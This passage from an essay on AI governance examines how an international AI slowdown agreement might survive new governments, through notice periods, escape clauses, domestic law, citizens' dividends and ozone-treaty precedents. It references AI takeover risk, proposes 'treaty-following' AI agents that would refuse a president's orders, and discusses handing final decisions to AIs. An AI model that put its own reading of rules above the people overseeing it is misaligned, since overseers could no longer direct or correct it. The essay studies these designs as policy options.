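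The scenario's schedule makes the first presidential handover seem especially dangerous. By January 2033, when the winner of the 2032 election takes office, compute would have grown about 100-fold, but the large numbers of AIs doing safety research at the level of top human experts would arrive only in the mid-2030s. A president who abandoned the deal on taking office would therefore inherit much of the extra speed but little of the extra safety research. By January 2037, compute would have grown about 2,500-fold, but those AIs would have been working for a year or two.

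Davidson fears that if the deal collapsed after China had caught up, and nobody destroyed the data centers, China would be much better placed to win the race and a single dictator could end up ruling the world. The rough equality that might keep an American president in the deal would therefore also make its failure worse for the United States. Davidson still thinks Plan A reduces the danger of an AI takeover by more than it increases the danger of Chinese dominance.

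### Fewer chips, or a full halt

Davidson would start by banning new data centers and chip factories while letting algorithms improve slowly. If the deal collapsed, countries would have to build the chips before they could use them. The drawback is that more efficient algorithms tend to be harder to understand and easier to steal. But governments could add chips later if needed, while it would be hard to persuade anyone to destroy chips that already existed. Kokotajlo calls this a very reasonable alternative, though he worries that nobody can uninvent an algorithm and that new kinds of AI could defeat existing safety methods. The ban might also be easier to defend to American voters, many of whom already oppose new data centers near their homes.

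Plan S, a near-total halt to AI development, would go further by stopping research as well. Factories could still make chips to run existing models while training was halted, so the plan would also have to limit chip production to keep the overhang small. If such a halt failed, the world would be roughly back where it started. Astral Codex Ten expects the same result from an agreement under which governments did nothing for fifty years.

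The AI Futures Project expects a halt to break down sooner than Plan A. According to Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the group thinks a deal has to keep moving forward and give people a dividend to retain their support. Kokotajlo adds that open projects could stay ahead of a secret one under Plan A, but that the secret project would eventually catch up under a halt.

The nuclear record gives some support to both views. Like the Partial Test Ban, a halt would mostly require a new president to refrain from something, which is simpler than negotiating how much to raise a limit. But the test ban still allowed underground testing, and a halt would give AI companies no comparable outlet. If the 2032 election is the most likely breaking point, the case for holding back chips is strongest in the first few years, because a hostile new president would then have fewer chips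 to race with.

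## Can an agreement be built to outlast the governments that signed it?

A failed agreement could leave the United States and China in a faster race than they face today, so its drafters have good reason to plan for governments that dislike it. Although they cannot choose who wins the 2032 US election or who succeeds Xi Jinping, they can influence what a new leader who opposes the agreement would have to do to end it, and who at home would object. Nobody has tried the proposed remedies on a commitment as demanding as a slowdown, so the evidence for them comes mostly from trade, the environment and arms control.

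### How long it lasts and how fast a member can leave

Finke recommends a five-year agreement during which members would set up an organisation to propose conditions for raising the limit on training compute. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society, which could include mass unemployment. If members had not agreed on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A member could leave earlier because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

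Finke would postpone setting the conditions because nobody can yet say precisely what would make advanced AI safe. A fixed date is easy to check but is a poor measure of the danger, while progress in safety research matters more but is harder to define. Finke also expects governments to change their minds about AI more quickly than about most subjects, and thinks an agreement that leaves them too little freedom is more likely to be broken.

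A short term reduces the number of handovers the agreement has to survive. One that ran from mid-2029 to mid-2034 would face only one change of president, in January 2033. But it would end unless its members acted to renew it, so a president who disliked it could let it run out, as New START did, instead of having to withdraw as from a treaty with no end date. Finke concedes that developers who expected no renewal would spend the last months preparing larger projects, and that a known end date gives lobbyists a deadline to organise around. Kato Kanji's faction in the Japanese navy organised around the first exit date in the Washington treaty.

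The four-month notice period for withdrawal, which is short by the usual standards, is a response to the threat of a non-member building a data center to catch up. *Exit Clauses* (Huysmans and Crombez, 2016) explains that the default is twelve months when a treaty allows members to leave but sets no notice period.

Finke's figure assumes that members could not see the outsider's data center coming. If they tracked chips as the MIRI draft proposes, they would have more warning and could accept a longer notice period. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) describes the theory that long notice periods should attract members, because each can still leave but none can do so suddenly. A long period would also protect the agreement from a new president's first impulses. The table shows when a US withdrawal would take effect if a president gave notice on January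 20, 2033.

| Notice period | Where it comes from | Exit takes effect | National elections in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Finke's proposal | May 20, 2033 | None |
| 6 months | ABM Treaty | July 20, 2033 | None |
| 12 months | Vienna Convention default | January 20, 2034 | None |
| 2 years | Washington Naval Treaty | January 20, 2035 | 2034 midterms |
| 50 months | Invented for comparison | March 20, 2037 | 2034 midterms, 2036 presidential election |

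The Paris climate agreement comes closest to the last row. Members could not give notice of withdrawal for three years after it took effect, and withdrawal took another year after notice. Trump announced the American exit on June 1, 2017, but it took effect only on November 4, 2020 (Huikuri 2023), the day after the presidential election. Joe Biden won and brought the country back in February 2021.

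The delay kept the United States in the Paris Agreement but did less to protect American climate policy. On the day he announced the withdrawal, Trump said the United States would cease all implementation, although his government later promised to meet its commitments until the country left. A president who similarly stopped enforcing a cap on AI training runs could do irreversible damage long before the notice period expired.

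Drafters could write a separate withdrawal clause for each of the two threats. A member could leave quickly if inspectors confirmed that an outsider was about to catch up, but only slowly for any other reason. Conditions like these are common. In *The Continent of International Law* (2016), the political scientist Barbara Koremenos argues that details such as notice periods and approval rules stop governments from abusing the flexibility that treaties give them. Under the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, a member at war cannot leave until the war ends, though no nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty.

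### Breaking a limit without leaving

Trade agreements offer a government in trouble another option. An escape clause lets it suspend a promise temporarily without violating or ending the agreement. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) models two countries that first bargain over the penalty for using the clause, then decide each year whether to keep trade open as pressure from domestic firms varies unpredictably.

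Their main result is that the penalty must be neither trivial nor prohibitive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that breaking a limit for a year is worth 2 to a government in an ordinary year and 10 when an important industry is collapsing, and that keeping the whole agreement is worth 8. The government does whatever leaves it best off.

| Penalty for using the clause | Ordinary year | Crisis year |
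|---|---|---|
| 1 | Uses the clause | Uses the clause |
| 5 | Keeps the limit | Uses the clause, then returns |
| 9 | Keeps the limit | Leaves for good |

If the penalty for using the escape clause is 9, using it in a crisis is worth 10 − 9 = 1 and leaving the agreement is worth 10 − 8 = 2, so the government leaves. The other side tolerates an escape at a penalty of 5 because it may need one itself. Rosendorff and Milner add that escape clauses make agreements easier to reach, since a government that can get temporary relief has less reason to hold out for perfect terms.

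Escape clauses would suit the pressure from an automation shock, because nobody can predict when its crises will come. But a government can lift a tariff after a bad year, while it can't erase the knowledge of how to build a model, so an escape clause for the training cap itself would be reckless. An escape clause could safely cover Plan A's caps on robots and growth, with a government that needed extra robot permits giving its rival the same number. A government could also refuse a scheduled rise in its own AI ceiling, which would do the other side little harm.

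Escape clauses have hardly any precedent in arms control. Rosendorff and Milner note that the SALT agreements had none. The average international agreement has a withdrawal clause but no escape clause, according to *(Re)discovering the continent*, the opening chapter of Koremenos's book.

### Writing the limits into domestic law

Friedman wants domestic laws that can survive a change of leaders. An American president can withdraw from a treaty without Congress but cannot repeal a statute. If Congress wrote the training cap and the chip register into law, a president who gave Beijing notice of withdrawal would still have to persuade Congress to free American companies from those rules, and repeal would normally need 60 votes in the Senate. Congress has also tried to restrict withdrawal itself, with a December 2023 law that forbids the president to leave NATO without the consent of two thirds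 of the Senate or an act of Congress, though no court has tested it.

A statute has little effect if the president declines to enforce it. In April 2024 large majorities in both parties in Congress voted to make TikTok's Chinese owner sell the app or lose the American market, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. Trump then repeatedly told the Justice Department not to enforce it. An AI law would also need regular updates, because algorithmic progress would make any threshold set as a fixed number of operations obsolete within a few years. Congress would have to revise the number itself or leave that to an agency, whose head the president appoints.

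A president would find it politically harder to stop enforcing an agreement that both parties support. In 1985 the Senate created a bipartisan group to follow the arms talks in Geneva, and the Senate later approved the resulting INF and START I treaties by large majorities. Republican presidents signed both, which probably mattered more to the votes, but senators who have followed a negotiation for years are harder to surprise. Each senator can, however, ask for concessions in return for support. An executive agreement avoids those concessions and can start sooner, so a president might sign one first and ask Congress for a law while the danger is still in the news. None of this would bind China, where the Party leadership makes the decision regardless of what the law says.

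### Paying the people who lose

Plan A addresses mass unemployment with a citizens' dividend. Astral Codex Ten reports that it starts at $25,000 a person in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for a steep fall in prices. Another account of the scenario gives $45,000 for 2032, so the early figures are uncertain. At today's population, $25,000 each would come to about $8.5 trillion a year, more than total federal spending in 2025. The dividend depends on the extraordinary growth the plan forecasts, so it could not be financed under a halt like MIRI's.

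The scenario ties the dividend to the production of compute, which could work against the agreement. Voters would get more money when compute grew faster, so a candidate could promise to raise their payments by abandoning the caps. Plan A already has governments issue tradable permits that limit growth. If the dividend came from selling those permits, ending the caps would end the dividend, and voters would have a reason to defend the caps.

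There is encouraging but limited evidence that compensating workers preserves support for open trade. Jude Hays, Sean Ehrlich and Clint Peinhardt found in 2005 that government spending on programmes for workers softened opposition to trade in rich democracies. Margalit reported in 2011 that job losses from foreign competition reduced the vote for the American president's party between 2000 and 2004, and that the reduction was smaller where the federal government had approved more of the affected workers for retraining and income support. Studies of welfare spending and populist voting have had more mixed results. The American programme that Margalit studied stopped approving new groups of workers in July 2022 because Congress had not renewed it. A new government can likewise end compensation while it is still party to the agreement.

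Alaska has kept its promise for longer. It amended its constitution in 1976 to create a fund for oil revenue and has paid residents an annual dividend since 1982. But politicians fight over the amount every year, and the 2025 payment of $1,000 was the lowest ever after inflation, according to the newsletter Burnery. This suggests that a universal payment is hard to abolish but easy to shrink. People who had lost their whole income to AI would notice a cut much more than Alaskans do.

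An automatic rule could make cuts harder. *AI Is Moving Fast*, by the New York civic group Citizens Union, proposes payments that begin when economic statistics cross a threshold, such as a sustained fall in the share of people working, so that no politician has to decide. The thresholds would need care because, as Trammell and Ho point out, inequality could grow greatly even if many well-paid jobs remained, with more income going to the owners of capital. Marinescu, in *Resilient by Design*, prefers to start with longer unemployment benefits, retraining and insurance against lower wages, plus a small universal payment, funded by a tax on the digital sector, that the government could raise if jobs became scarce everywhere. This approach would cost far less than Plan A's dividend and would suit the modest job losses of 2026.

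A wide range of politicians and executives now favour sharing AI's wealth. Saunders, in *Everyone Agrees the AI Dividend Should Happen...and That's Kinda the Problem*, cites Senator Elizabeth Warren, who would tax data centers' electricity, and the heads of AI companies, including Sam Altman, who wants every American to own a share of what AI creates. They agree much less on who should pay. Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's AI safety law, thinks the chance to enact a dividend will disappear once wealth is concentrated. Political groups funded by AI billionaires spent heavily to keep him out of Congress, according to Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026). If he is right about the timing, a dividend has to become law before or alongside the agreement, not after the first wave of layoffs.

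### Small steps or no time

Friedman would begin with obligations that a new leader could keep with little sacrifice. Governments would tell each other about large projects, allow limited visits to declared civilian data centers, use shared tests for catastrophic abilities and ease export controls in ways either side could reverse. Third parties would settle disputes. Plan A would be a possible endpoint far in the future. Friedman notes that the AI Futures Project's own assessment lists core work on inspections and monitoring as not started or behind schedule, yet the project's scenario goes from prototypes to worldwide enforcement in about three years.

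US-Soviet cooperation during the Cold War followed roughly this path. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, and American inspectors first watched the Soviet Union destroy missiles under the INF Treaty in 1988. The *Qiushi* essay also recommends starting with less sensitive subjects, which suggests that Beijing would accept Friedman's approach more easily than Plan A.

Twenty-five years may not be available. Astral Codex Ten warns that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion could happen in the late 2020s or early 2030s and take a year or two, less time than the United States took to leave the Paris agreement. Small agreements also survive partly because they require little, so ten years of successful notifications would not prove that either country would accept a cap. A modest deal can also use up the political will for a stronger one if voters think it has solved the problem.

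The two approaches conflict less over what to do first. Monitoring equipment, trained inspectors and a register of chips take years to prepare and would be useful for a small agreement or a large one. Governments could start preparing them now under Friedman's terms and still move quickly if a serious accident changed opinion. This would not satisfy people who think the danger is already too close, but they have not found a government willing to go faster.

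### AI agents and chips that refuse

*Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes that governments design their AI agents to follow instructions loyally except where an action would breach a particular treaty. If a new president secretly ordered a training run above the treaty's cap, these agents would refuse to help. If they did most of the research, the president would have to find people willing to do it instead, and the work would go more slowly. The article suggests that treaties could also limit agents' ability to carry out uncontrollably rapid AI research.

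AI agents built to follow treaties would help most against a leader who wants to cheat. They would not stop a leader from withdrawing openly, because the agents would have no treaty left to follow once the notice period expired. A government could also switch to agents without the restriction, and its rival would have to inspect its systems to find out. The article focuses on agents that states deploy and leaves private companies' agents for later, although companies would do most of the training that a slowdown agreement limits.

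So far, developers have trained models on written rules of conduct, and Scale AI, an American company, has marketed a military model whose training data included the laws of war. But making a capable model reliably obey a text, even when its user objects, is close to the alignment problem that the agreement is supposed to give researchers time to solve. AI agents that reliably follow a treaty might therefore arrive too late to protect it in its first years.

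Chips that need joint permission would be simpler, and Plan A already includes them in its system of mutually assured compute destruction. Nuclear weapons offer a partial precedent. Since the 1960s, coded locks have stopped NATO allies from arming the American bombs on their territory without American approval. But those locks protect one owner's weapons, while an AI agreement would give two rivals power over each other. Joint permission could restrain a president who wanted to race, but a rival could also use it to extract concessions on trade or Taiwan.

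### Supporters who gain: the Montreal Protocol

The ozone treaties have survived better than any other agreement Finke examined. The Vienna Convention, signed in 1985, committed governments to research but required no cuts. The Montreal Protocol followed two years later and limited production of CFCs, the gases in refrigerators and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer. Nearly every country has ratified both treaties, and none has left either, although members can leave with a year's notice.

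Fear of skin cancer helped, but the protocol also gave powerful groups a reason to support it:

1. DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, endorsed international limits in 1986. It was well placed to develop replacements and preferred one global rule to strict American rules that its foreign competitors could ignore.
2. The protocol banned members from buying CFCs from countries outside it, so staying out meant losing customers.
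3. In 1990 members created a fund to help poorer countries pay for the change.
4. Members could tighten existing limits by vote, without asking every parliament to ratify them again.

The Senate approved the Montreal Protocol 83–0 in 1988. In 2016, governments amended it to cut HFCs, gases that had replaced CFCs but warm the climate. Trump's first administration never sent the amendment to the Senate. But manufacturers had invested in the next generation of gases and lobbied for the cuts, and in December 2020 Trump signed a law requiring them. The Senate approved the amendment in 2022 with 21 Republican votes. A domestic law and an industry that stood to profit sustained the agreement through two changes of the party in the White House, during the same years in which the United States left the Paris agreement and rejoined it.

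Copying this for AI would be difficult because AI developers, unlike DuPont, would have no substitute to sell. Under the MIRI draft, existing models and narrow systems would not replace the profits investors expect from more capable AI. More companies could benefit from Plan A, including chipmakers, business customers and developers trailing the leaders. But the leading American developers would lose their advantage, and they have the most money to spend on the 2032 election.

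The rule on trade would transfer better to an AI agreement. A country that left could lose access to Taiwanese chips and Dutch chip-making machines. That threat would be serious for China as long as it needs them, but much weaker for the United States, because Taiwan depends on American protection and would be unlikely to cut off American companies to punish an American president.

Finke would adapt the ozone model by applying limits first and leaving the conditions for relaxing them until later. Ozone loss was slow enough for governments to spend two years on research before limiting anything, but AI moves much faster. With limits first, companies would lose money before anyone had developed an alternative business for them, which is the reverse of the order that won DuPont's support.

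### Should voters be able to leave?

The remedies that make an agreement harder to leave also take a choice away from voters. Under Plan A, someone who turned 18 in 2034 would inherit limits, foreign inspectors and perhaps mass unemployment that other people's representatives had accepted. Opponents would not need to argue about AI. Britain's Leave campaign won with the slogan "Take back control", and an agreement without an exit would give populist candidates the same argument. Finke warns that too little freedom leads governments to break their promises, and this applies to voters too.

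The terms could deepen the resentment. A critic of the AI Futures Project's plan objects that governments could read almost everything people do with AI. By the critic's account, the plan would allow up to 100 billion H100-equivalents of computing power with no guarantee against storing customers' conversations, about 100 million with a partial guarantee, and 100,000 with a full one. Only roughly 0.1% of the total would therefore carry any guarantee. A later government could drop even those guarantees without breaking its agreement with China.

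One of the plan's authors replied to the critic that surveillance would be worse on most other paths, where fewer companies would control the best AI and the public would know less about it. The author added that the plan would still work with much more private use of AI and without its ban on publishing the weights of advanced models, so changing the terms could meet that objection.

One defense of binding later voters is that they would also lose their say if a superintelligence killed them or one company controlled it. Democracies already bind their successors through constitutions and public debt when they think the alternative is worse. This argument persuades only people who believe in the danger, and a future majority might not. Drafters therefore have reason to make withdrawal slow but not impossible. If the notice period were longer than a presidential term, opponents of the agreement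 would have to win two elections to leave, and supporters could use the second campaign to change voters' minds.

That compromise would not cover the last step of Plan A, the transfer of some final decisions to aligned AIs. Astral Codex Ten argues that the transfer would protect people from leaders who break the deal or attempt a coup. But voters who regretted it might be unable to reverse it, so consent to a slowdown in 2029 could not reasonably count as consent to the transfer in 2040.
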